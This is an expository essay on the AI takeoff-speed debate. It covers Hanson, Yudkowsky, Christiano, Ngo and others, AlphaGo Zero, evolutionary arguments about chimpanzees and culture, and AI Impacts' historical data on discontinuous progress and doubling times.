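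Yudkowsky thought Hanson's forecast was too low because it modelled a world that gained only more workers. Hanson commented on a draft that leaving something out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this in general but thought Hanson's omissions all pushed the forecast in the same direction. He offered no growth rate of his own. The paper contains equations for mutations and for Moore's law, but none for the returns an AI would get. He presented those returns as an open problem and proposed that each side write down its assumed return curves, so that some could be ruled out using historical evidence.

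### Why Hanson remained unpersuaded

In 2012, Yudkowsky complained that farming and industry were Hanson's "one true analogy" for AI. Hanson answered in February 2013 that he had never claimed that a hidden law made such events alike, only that the past transitions provided "a useful, if weak, data-driven prior". He argued that dozens of influences on growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but growth had sped up suddenly and stayed faster only three times. He accepted that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new influence, but thought it unlikely that one more would cause a foom.

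This gives a low starting probability, but it treats self-redesign as a typical member of a long list, and Yudkowsky's main argument was that it is not typical. Hanson still wanted to settle that question with the tested categories of growth economics.

Hanson argued against foom again in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in an Overcoming Bias post called *I Still Don't Get Foom*. He used "intelligence" to mean only average ability across many mental tasks. He argued that each task uses many specialised parts of the brain, which he called modules, and that a system probably needs thousands of good modules to perform well across a wide range of tasks. Human modules differ only slightly from those of other primates, he wrote, and he again credited culture with the human lead.

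Hanson mainly asked how one project could improve software faster than the rest of the world combined. Better software helps everyone write better software, not only the project that made it. A project can keep its discoveries secret from rivals, but it then gives up the income from selling them. In his years as an AI researcher, Hanson had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

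Hanson asked readers to imagine someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry and waves it about in the town square. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expected the same of superintelligence. He again made an exception for emulations.

The reply is strongest if intelligence consists of thousands of separately improved modules. Hanson based that view mainly on experience with software and innovation, while Yudkowsky based the opposite view mainly on the brain. In 2017 they began arguing about a new example, a program that played the board game Go.

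### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already beaten leading Go professionals with AlphaGo. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and it first learned from games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games. It played against itself, looked ahead to find better moves than the network had first suggested, and trained the network to suggest those moves. After three days it was better than any human, and it went on to become the strongest version yet, running on four of Google's specialised chips.

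Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program's success as evidence against Hanson's view for three reasons. The program became stronger without using any of the Go knowledge that players had built up over centuries, although Hanson had said that accumulated content was what mattered. One laboratory had built it with a simple design, without needing components from a large market of specialised firms. And within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human.

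He admitted that he had not foreseen this either, and had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. He thought reality had turned out more extreme than his own position. But AlphaGo Zero did not redesign its own learning method, so it is evidence that progress can be fast, not that self-improvement causes fast progress. The speed is also less striking over a longer period. Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year since 1980. DeepMind estimated that the first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, which is close to that trend. The sharpest gains came with later versions.

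Hanson replied that he had always accepted that AI could improve quickly at particular tasks, but he doubted that one system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat humans at something. Programs sort lists far faster than people, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, predicts better than people do in many fields. He considered AlphaGo Zero a valuable addition to these tools but saw no reason to think it was nearly the last one needed.

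He also clarified that architecture can matter a great deal in a simple tool, but that most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, where the details matter more. He thought progress, averaged over all tasks, had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

Go is unusually easy for a program to learn by itself because the rules are fixed, the whole position is visible, and the program can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, but pointed out that humans had needed centuries to learn the same game. Before the end of the year, DeepMind also applied the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. This showed that the method was not specific to Go, though both games share the features that make Go easy to learn.

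Hanson agreed that neither view was easy to prove wrong. He thought the best evidence would be how complex the most broadly capable systems turned out to be, and at the time the main example was the human brain. Some years later the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. These language models used a simple standard design and a lot of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs at tasks they had not been separately trained to do.

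## Christiano's 2018 answer: evolution was not selecting for usefulness

Christiano posted *Takeoff speeds* on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018. In one section he explained why humans are so far ahead of chimpanzees without supposing that intelligence has a threshold. He argued that selection had started to reward something new, which can produce a jump even if selection never gets stronger. Yudkowsky had instead credited an unusually rich supply of better brain designs within reach.

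### From fitness to usefulness

Christiano argued that "chimps are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful" (quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano). Natural selection improves the traits that help an animal leave descendants. A chimpanzee has to find food and hold its own among other chimpanzees, and it gains very little from designing tools, doing science or building on what earlier generations learned. Christiano accepted that these abilities overlap somewhat with the ones a chimpanzee needs, since evolution did eventually produce humans. But he thought the overlap was small enough that chimpanzees might become much better at science through simple changes that evolution had never made.

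The traits that selection favors can also change quickly. When a species or its surroundings change, a skill that made no difference to survival may begin to matter, and selection then starts to improve it. That skill would show almost no progress for millions of years and then improve rapidly. Christiano thought the same was true of human technology, where abrupt changes happen all the time in features that nobody is working on. For example, a carmaker that has cut fuel use by a few percent every year might switch to electric motors and make its cars far quieter in a single year, without ever having tried to reduce noise.

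AI developers want useful systems from the start and will keep wanting them. If a simple change makes an AI much better at research, they have a reason to adopt it at once. Christiano therefore expected usefulness to improve about as steadily as fitness does under natural selection.

Christiano gave two reasons why evolution was not selecting for usefulness, even though it has always selected for fitness and humans, who have taken over the planet, are extraordinarily fit. First, natural selection can't look ahead, as Yudkowsky had also noted in 2008. Second, it acts on individuals, while most of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. Someone who teaches a whole band to make a better fish trap feeds other people's children as well as their own, so selection favors teaching much less than its eventual value to humanity would suggest.

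Christiano conceded that as developers train a neural network, adjusting its parameters in many small steps, a skill can go from irrelevant to important and then improve rapidly. He thought this often happened inside a single system but not across the whole field of machine learning.

### Two curves and two explanations

A made-up example shows how steady selection can produce a sudden change. Suppose selection adds 10 points to a species' fitness in every period. For the first 90 periods, the ability to build on other animals' knowledge does almost nothing for fitness, so it grows by only 0.1 points a period, as a by-product of other changes. Then conditions change, and half of all improvement goes into this ability, which now grows by 5 points a period.

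| Period | Fitness | Building on knowledge, with selection from period 90 | Building on knowledge, with selection from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 3 | 150 |
| 60 | 600 | 6 | 300 |
| 90 | 900 | 9 | 450 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 59 | 500 |

In the last ten periods, fitness keeps rising by the same 10 points as before, but the ability to build on knowledge grows more than sixfold. A breeder who had rewarded this ability from the start would have seen no break. The breeder would have passed the final level of 59 by period 12, which is why Christiano expects AI to become useful early.

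The same example can be written as an equation:

improvement in an ability per period = r × w

Here w is the share of selection directed at the ability, and r is the improvement that would result if all selection were directed at it. In the table, r stays at 10 while w rises from 1 percent to 50 percent, but a sudden rise in r would produce the same jump. Yudkowsky interprets the rise of humans as a rise in r, because brains had reached a part of the design space rich in improvements, while Christiano interprets it as a rise in w. We can't tell which is right from a record of what hominids achieved, because it shows only the product of w and r.

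Human technology doesn't usually develop the way apes evolved into humans, which might suggest that intelligence is unlike other technologies. Christiano thought a change in what evolution was selecting for explained the difference more simply. The more probable this explanation was to begin with, he argued, the less anyone can learn about intelligence from the human case.

To see why, let s be the probability that evolution would produce such a jump even if intelligence has no threshold. If it does have one, the probability of a jump is at most 1. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

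odds of a threshold after seeing humans ≤ odds before ÷ s

Someone who starts out giving a threshold a 10 percent chance can then reach at most these probabilities:

| s | Highest probability of a threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.01 | 92% |

The human case is therefore weak evidence for anyone who finds Christiano's explanation plausible, but it may be strong evidence for anyone who finds it far-fetched. Estimating s is hard because Christiano thought of the explanation when he already knew how human evolution had turned out, and it is easy to overrate a story made up to fit the facts.

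One check is to look for similar bursts elsewhere in evolution. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo suggested multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of many new animal forms about 540 million years ago, as possible cases. He also considered runaway sexual selection, in which a new preference among mates quickly exaggerates a trait. He thought this was better described as a change in what evolution rewards than as a species suddenly getting much fitter in the same environment. Christiano's explanation depends on such a change, so these cases make s somewhat higher, though they involve much simpler traits than the ability to do science.

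### AI Impacts on apes and brain size

A day before Christiano's post, AI Impacts gave much the same answer under the heading "Hominid variation". Evolution does not seem to have selected for the activities humans are good at. It selected for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and AI Impacts found it quite unclear whether humans were better at this than earlier hominids by an unusual margin. Earlier hominids may have been just as far ahead of less well-adapted animals.

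AI Impacts drew a more concrete conclusion than Christiano. If someone selected for human-like success, it should be possible to make an agent with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a human but somewhat less capable. There would then be useful minds at every size on the way to ours, and the uselessness of chimpanzees would be weak evidence about AI systems of similar size. Christiano later went further on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying it was conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat humans at both. Nobody had built such a mind, so this was a prediction from the argument and not evidence for it.

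Like Hanson, AI Impacts doubted that individual intelligence explained human success, and suspected that much of it came from language and other ways of sharing discoveries. AI Impacts mentioned groups to question which ability had produced the jump, whereas Christiano used them to explain why selection had neglected a valuable ability.

AI Impacts replied separately to the argument from brain size, which Alexander later made with neuron counts. If extra hardware brought such large gains, the group argued, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time AI reached any particular level. A large, cheap improvement would remain only if something else, such as the discovery of a new algorithm, had suddenly made extra hardware useful. That sudden change would itself be a jump and would need its own explanation.

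The group called the argument from hominids and brain size weak but listed findings that could make it compelling. It wanted to know whether individual humans are radically better than apes on particular mental tests, and whether evolution might have selected for those abilities, even indirectly. It also asked how much of human success came from individual ability and how closely brain size correlated with important skills. If humans are far better than apes at something evolution had been selecting for all along, a change in what evolution selected for could not explain the jump.

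### Steep ground

A blogger called tristanm soon objected, in *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* (2018), that a sudden jump in intelligence isn't explained away by evolution selecting for something else. The post treats the possible designs for a mind as a landscape, where each point is a design and its height is that design's intelligence. Evolution crosses this landscape in short steps, because children differ only slightly from their parents. If it suddenly gains a lot of height, the ground there must be steep, whatever evolution was selecting for.

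AI developers who aim directly at intelligence might see faster changes than evolution did, just as a climber looking for steep ground should find it more often than someone who wanders. They may also understand enough to jump from one design to a very different one, which evolution cannot do.

tristanm conceded that some landscapes would behave as Christiano expected, with a gentle direct route and a cliff on the roundabout one. But nobody knew enough about intelligence to say which kind of landscape it has. tristanm concluded that human evolution was still small but positive evidence for sudden progress. Another reader put the objection more simply: if evolution stumbled on intelligence while selecting for something else, people who look for it on purpose can stumble on it too.

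Sammy Martin, who had defended Christiano's argument in a 2020 post about discontinuous progress, replied to tristanm. He rejected the idea that evolution had been selecting indirectly for intelligence all along. On Christiano's account, that selection began only very late, so what happened before then is irrelevant, and the rise in intelligence that followed could have been smooth, though fast by evolutionary standards. Martin had compared this with powered flight, which few people worked on until a burst of effort brought rapid success. The long wait beforehand did not show that steady work on flight had failed.

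In terms of the equation, tristanm was right that a rise in w has little effect unless r is fairly high. Natural selection could not have produced humans so quickly if improvements had been extremely hard to find. But a threshold requires r to rise, and this does not show that r was lower among earlier apes. How steep the ascent looks also depends on the timescale. Five million years at 20 years a generation gives 250,000 rounds of selection, so the ascent took many small steps. AI developers might make an equally smooth ascent in months or in decades, depending on how much they gain at each step and how long each step takes.

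Martin concluded that evolution tells us little about AI in either direction. Like tristanm, he thought the question depended mostly on knowledge of intelligence itself. He proposed listing the developments that general AI still needed and asking whether any of them would cause a jump.

### Why chimpanzees have so little culture

Two years after Christiano's post, Ngo complained that such an influential argument had received very little scrutiny. He called it the "changing selection pressures argument", a name Issawiki also uses, and divided it into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had always selected for culture, meaning the ability to learn from others and build on what they know. The second is that AI developers, unlike evolution, will always pursue whatever makes their systems more capable.

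To test the claim about evolution, he asked whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He put the chance at 50 percent. Chimpanzees have good memories and social skills, he argued, but they lack language, and so do parrots, which can pronounce words. He considered three reasons for this and estimated how likely each was to be the main one:

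- Culture isn't very useful to an animal until its other mental skills are close to human level (40 percent).
- Culture would be useful, but evolution does not select for it directly (45 percent).
- Cultural skills are too complex for such an animal to acquire (15 percent).

Only the 45 percent explanation fits Christiano's argument well. Language is useless to a lone speaker, so a mutation that helps one animal talk may bring it no benefit. Listeners also need some protection against lies, and speakers need something in return for useful information. Ngo found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. But he pointed out that many kinds of altruism face similar obstacles and evolved anyway, often by starting among relatives. If a little culture had been valuable to chimpanzees, it is puzzling that it never started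 the same way.

If culture becomes useful only at a certain point, the jump would have happened even under constant selection. Ngo cited work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. When each copy of a skill has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, the skill passes through about 10 animals on average before it is lost. That number rises to about 20 at 95 percent and about 100 at 99 percent. A slightly better memory could therefore make culture far more valuable. Larger social groups might have a similar effect.

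A commenter replied that some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish, for example, is easier to teach than building a house. So the number of skills a species can pass on might rise gradually, even if each skill has its own abrupt threshold. Ngo thought this was a good point but expected accurate copying to matter more when skills depend on one another, as skills do in a growing culture.

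Complexity would also make a jump in AI more likely. Human infants' remarkable ability to learn language may depend on general mental abilities that took a long time to evolve. If so, even developers who had always wanted a particular skill might fail to produce it for years, then succeed quickly once their systems had everything it depends on.

*What role should evolutionary analogies play* (2021) describes a related objection by a blogger called calebo. A species might spend a long time getting better at learning alone before it starts learning from others, at which point its existing abilities would suddenly become much more productive. AI could develop in a similar way if researchers spent years improving its ability to learn alone before making it good at learning from other systems. However, present-day language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so, unlike chimpanzees,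 they have access to accumulated culture from the start of training.

### Whether developers would overlook something

Ngo thought that even if evolution had missed a simple improvement for millions of years, AI researchers might also miss one, though for less time. He gave only a 30 percent chance that they would continually pursue every simple and powerful change. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, for example, had led many researchers to dismiss neural networks. He also doubted that anyone watching chimpanzees before humans existed would have predicted enormous benefits from culture. He noted that researchers still understood little about how the human brain works, even though they have it as an example.

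Ngo expected Christiano to answer with evidence that sudden jumps are rare in other technologies, even though other fields must have overlooked important ideas too. Ngo replied that machine learning differs from most engineering because people choose only the general design of a system, and an automatic training process fills in the details.

This might make an overlooked idea more powerful by the time someone finds it. While researchers look in the wrong place, computing power keeps getting cheaper. If more computing power can replace the missing idea, as when a chess program searches more moves instead of evaluating them better, progress continues and the idea adds less when it arrives. But if the idea helps researchers use computing power better, the delay makes the eventual jump larger. Ngo guessed that AI had moved from the first situation towards the second, though he was very uncertain.

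Researchers also don't know in detail how a trained network works, which makes it harder to notice what it lacks. Even when they know what they want, they may be unable to express it as a training goal. They might train an AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over to more important ones. Ngo said GPT-3 had worked this way. It was trained to predict the next word in a text, and its ability to translate or answer questions was a by-product.

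tristanm had raised a similar problem in 2018, when he pointed out that researchers mostly improve scores on narrow tests instead of intelligence itself. This is the most serious weakness in Christiano's comparison, because a by-product is precisely what he expects to change abruptly. His reply would be that the field also selects among whole systems, and developers abandon methods that produce nothing useful. Ngo accepted that such problems had so far occurred only inside individual systems. He expected them to matter more as systems became more general and people understood them less.

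He also mentioned a reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in animals. An AI that can do only part of a job may still be valuable because people can do the rest. A system with nineteen of twenty necessary skills may therefore be very useful, even if an animal with the same gap would die.

### Rohin Shah's replies

In the discussion of Ngo's post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah defended Christiano. He thought simple changes to chimpanzees obviously existed, since humans had evolved from similar animals. To him, the important difference was what evolution and AI development select for. Even if AI developers searched as blindly as evolution, he would expect smooth progress as long as they kept selecting systems for usefulness.

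Ngo defined a simple change as one that about 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce. He also proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys by always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected their progress to be much more continuous than human evolution had been, and Ngo leaned slightly the other way. The experiment is a good way to state the disagreement because it fixes the goal of selection and leaves only the question of how hard that goal is to reach.

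Ngo took Christiano to be arguing that evolution had been "dumb in certain ways", and saw AI researchers as dumb in some ways too. Shah objected that evolution "wasn't trying, not that it was dumb". He compared evolution to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra to understand general relativity and learns it quickly because physics involves so much mathematics. A graph of the physicist's ability in algebra would jump suddenly, but that would not mean the physicist had been bad at learning algebra before. To be consistent, Shah wanted to stop talking about what evolution tries to do and ask only which traits it selects.

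Ngo answered that, because culture eventually helps a species enormously, it is fair to say either that evolution was not selecting for culture or that it was selecting for fitness badly. He noted that Christiano had written about both. Shah agreed that the second description was not wrong but didn't find it useful, because evolution is so much worse than people at planning ahead. He asked whether a monkey with a mutation for a little culture would have more children. If it would not, evolution would not have favoured culture, however valuable it later became.

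Shah's distinction answers Ngo's comparison between two poor searchers, but it leaves open whether the useful abilities were within reach. Shah said he would take Ngo's worry more seriously if Ngo could show that AI developers are not selecting for intelligence. Ngo came closest to showing this with the problem of misleading training goals, but neither of them could measure how serious that problem was.

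Another commenter asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo gave Christiano's two claims probabilities of 50 and 30 percent. If the claims are independent, the chance that both hold is only 15 percent, which seems to leave an 85 percent chance that Yudkowsky was right. Ngo replied that he was answering a rebuttal to one piece of support for the claim that AI will improve itself very fast, and that each further step left more room for a badly framed question. He also thought the two questions were hard to separate, so multiplying their probabilities may be a mistake. If Christiano's rebuttal fails, the evidence from apes regains some force but does not prove that takeoff will be fast.

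Ngo found the argument plausible overall but "far from fully convincing". He added that Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected much faster change than most people did, and that it might be more useful to compare their views with Hanson's.

### What follows if Christiano is right

If the change in selection fully explains the human lead, then the lead is no longer a reason to expect either a jump or smooth progress in AI. Even if developers keep w constant, usefulness jumps whenever r does, for example because a new idea makes many improvements possible at once. Part of Yudkowsky's 2021 rebuttal was that the human case is still evidence about r.

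A writer for MIRI pointed out in an online discussion that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had also said there was little evolutionary selection for general intelligence, and had used this to argue for a fast takeoff. If an ability appears after little selection for it, people who pursue it deliberately may find it soon, and AI may not need to resemble a human to become powerful. Both inferences are reasonable. The premise suggests that useful AI could come earlier than a comparison with animals implies, but it doesn't determine whether AI will arrive gradually.

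Christiano had a separate reason to expect gradual progress, which a reader of his 2018 post summarised and he confirmed. Developers have to trade off qualities such as speed and generality, and the best available combinations usually improve slowly because so many people are already trying to improve them. He added that this conclusion did not depend on Hanson's more detailed claims about minds being messy and having many parts, and that he disagreed with many of those claims. His case for a gradual takeoff therefore rests on how technologies normally improve when people work hard on them, and the relevant evidence is the historical record of technology and economic growth.

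## Economic history restated as doubling times and rates of sudden progress

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued for gradual progress and defined a slow takeoff as one in which a complete four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. People could check this definition against events. Like Hanson, he measured takeoff by world output, but he did not forecast a particular growth rate. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

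### The four-year test

If output grows at a steady annual rate g, then

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years |
| 9.1% | 8 years |
| 18.9% | 4 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 41.4% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

World output grows by about 3 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff includes four years in which growth averages about six times the present rate. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, one contributor points out that China, South Korea and other East Asian economies have had double-digit growth. But they were catching up with richer countries and could copy their methods, which the world as a whole cannot do.

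The growth need not be steady. Suppose output grows by 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent in four successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Output grows by a factor of 2.08 over the first four years, so Christiano would call this takeoff slow, although it went from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling within five years. If output instead grows by 3, 5, 10 and 30 percent before the doubling, it rises only 55 percent over those four years, and he would call the takeoff fast.

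A commenter on *a slow takeoff might still look fast* worked out roughly how quickly AI's contribution would have to grow to produce a fast takeoff. Suppose AI can replace people at any task, so that total output is simply AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the figures are:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
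| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Tripling is therefore close to the dividing line. If AI output grew tenfold every year, total output would first double in a single year when AI output rose from an eighth of human output to one and a quarter times human output. Total output would have grown only about 27 percent over the previous four years, even with human output growing by 3 percent a year.

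Christiano thought the slower case more likely. A commenter on *heretical thoughts on ai* quotes him as writing that AI capable of producing 50 percent growth would come before AI capable of producing 100 percent growth, probably by years rather than months or decades. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". He considered output a good indicator of other effects, including large military advantages. Yudkowsky, however, expects output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

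This view keeps Hanson's expectation that growth will speed up across a whole economy before any single system becomes overwhelming. It drops the emulations, which looked less likely to come first once machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading, as Alexander noted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. It also drops the fixed sequence of growth modes, so it no longer predicts how fast the economy will eventually grow.

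Hanson's forecast would probably count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. A new sector that doubles every two weeks grows from a thousandth of the old economy's size to a thousand times its size in 40 weeks, which leaves no time for a four-year doubling. Hanson's more gradual version, in which growth takes about three years to go from normal to a doubling every year, is a borderline case. So although both gradualists expected the gains to spread widely, they disagreed about how much warning people would get from the economy.

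### How AI Impacts counted sudden jumps

Christiano argued that a worse version usually comes first, and he thought this argument had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts had been examining that record for three years when he wrote. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in April 2020, sets out the results.

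AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation.

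It examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, spread over 20 of the trends. Most of these came from trends so noisy or short that the jump did not mean much. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced them:

| Event | What it improved | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
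| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
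| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy and a chain reaction that works only above a critical mass. By the time physicists understood that such weapons were possible, it was already worth spending enormous sums on them, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

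The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends heavily on how one extends the old trend. Explosives had gone through two doublings in a thousand years, and nuclear weapons added about eleven more, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the same pace. If the old trend is extended as a straight line instead, the jump equals about three million years of progress. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump of 400 years if ship size had been growing steadily, either linearly or exponentially. But the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, and if ships in general were on that curve, the jump shrinks to between 11 and 13 years.

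Some famous inventions produced no large jump. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was worth 10 to 25 years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts found that American syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. An existing treatment worked about as well but was much more unpleasant.

Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can stay hidden. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed that record-breaking liners reached six years later. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only slightly ahead of the trend. But no aeroplane had the range to cross without stopping until 1919, and by then aeroplanes were much faster. The first to do it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes, instead of Atlantic crossings, could have predicted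 the jump, and Grace thought the same was true of missiles. An AI could likewise improve steadily on laboratory tests for years and then change an industry abruptly, once it became reliable enough to work without help.

### What a low base rate can support

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, including some suggested in response to a bounty it had offered, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. Even so, the study made Grace think that jumps were "more common than I thought previously", though still not very common. In 2018 AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years of progress and called the base rate "extremely low". By 2020 it had found fifteen events that clearly departed from the trend by that much.

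The group found that a trend had, on average, about one chance in a thousand per year of a large, robust jump, or 2 percent over twenty years. But such jumps accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in a trend. The second figure suits the takeoff question better, because that question is whether the progress from slightly below human ability to well above it will arrive all at once, whatever year it happens in. A chance of about one in seven is low but hard to ignore, even if it is an overestimate.

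Jumps were also more common in trends that tracked features of products, such as the size of a ship, which are useful but are not the main purpose of the work. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in what people are trying to improve, although Grace left open whether more effort makes a trend smoother.

In 2018 AI Impacts had given an economic reason to expect this. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more valuable once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the speed of the best gun may jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons partly fit this pattern, because the group found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion. However, the argument requires that manufacturers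 know beforehand how valuable the higher speed would be, and that reaching it is expensive. A cheap, unexpected discovery could still bring a sudden gain in value.

So the base rate is a good reason to ask anyone who predicts a jump in AI what makes AI different. In 1940 a physicist could have given an excellent answer for nuclear weapons, and Christiano thought nobody had given a comparably good one for AI. The study also found no jump of more than ten years in two measures of AI progress, the playing strength of chess programs and the errors of image-recognition programs. But these are only two cases, and the image data went back only two years.

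But the base rate doesn't rule out a takeoff that surprises people. AI Impacts measured jumps against the earlier trend, so a technology that is already improving quickly can change enormously without counting as a jump. In Alexander's example of an AI whose IQ triples every year, two years of progress arriving at once would raise its IQ from 22 to 200, but a two-year jump is far too small to count in the study. Good's intelligence explosion would not count either. AI Impacts responded to that idea separately, saying that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world.

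Many jumps also marked the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace considered this a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds up, individual technologies give some support to Hanson's picture of growth modes, and a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress soon afterwards.

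The hardest problem is deciding which field AI belongs to. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), a log of conversations from late 2021 that MIRI published in February 2022, Christiano argued that many people will work on something if it is obviously valuable, and that progress in well-funded fields is mostly gradual. A commenter objected that this depends on where one draws the field's boundary. Few people were working on aeroplanes when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many had worked on flight if one includes balloons and airships. If an obscure method produces powerful AI, one can always say afterwards that the method was a separate, small field.

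Christiano answered that a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it replaces. In a large field, people notice it and invest heavily well before it catches up, as they did with solar power and digital computers. This is a better argument than the base rate alone because it explains why jumps should get rarer as the stakes rise. It still allows for a method that overtakes everything else within a year or two of appearing. The commenter thought this was more likely in software, where turning an idea into a finished product takes less work.

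The same commenter imagined a world in which a particle collider might destroy everything, and argued that nobody there would judge the danger by comparing the collider's cost with world output. Christiano replied that he was predicting fairly continuous growth in AI capabilities, but did not infer from this that AI was safe or even that the risk would emerge gradually.

### Two precedents from the rise of farming

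Because Christiano's test compares one doubling with another, people can apply it to any period of history. In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the group asked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first completing a doubling in four times as many. It used estimates from Wikipedia, most of which come from DeLong, and found two apparent cases:

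- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years. It had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years. It had probably never before doubled in as few as 24,000. At the rate of growth just before this period, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.

A third candidate, the doubling of output in the 300 years after 1300, failed. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200. It also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was a recovery.

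The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, so it was a slow takeoff by Christiano's standard. This agrees with Hanson's fitted curves, where the switch to farming is sharp and the switch to industry is very gradual. But the two results are not independent, because Hanson also relied mostly on DeLong's figures.

Those figures are unreliable for such early dates. If output exactly doubled in each of the two periods, but the true figure for 4000 BC was 30 percent higher than the estimate, the earlier doubling time falls to about 4,400 years and the later one rises to about 1,600. The later doubling is then no longer a precedent, because it is less than three times as fast as the one before. But the same correction strengthens the earlier precedent, and only a much larger error would remove both.

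Christiano at first overlooked this result. In the 2022 comments he described his threshold as one that would "break any plausible quantitative historical precedent". When a commenter pointed him to the AI Impacts check, he admitted he had been wrong. He remained somewhat sceptical of the numbers and suspected that later revisions would make the early accelerations look gentler, but he did not expect a fourfold speed-up to look very strange even then. He revised his description to say a fast takeoff would probably resemble the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

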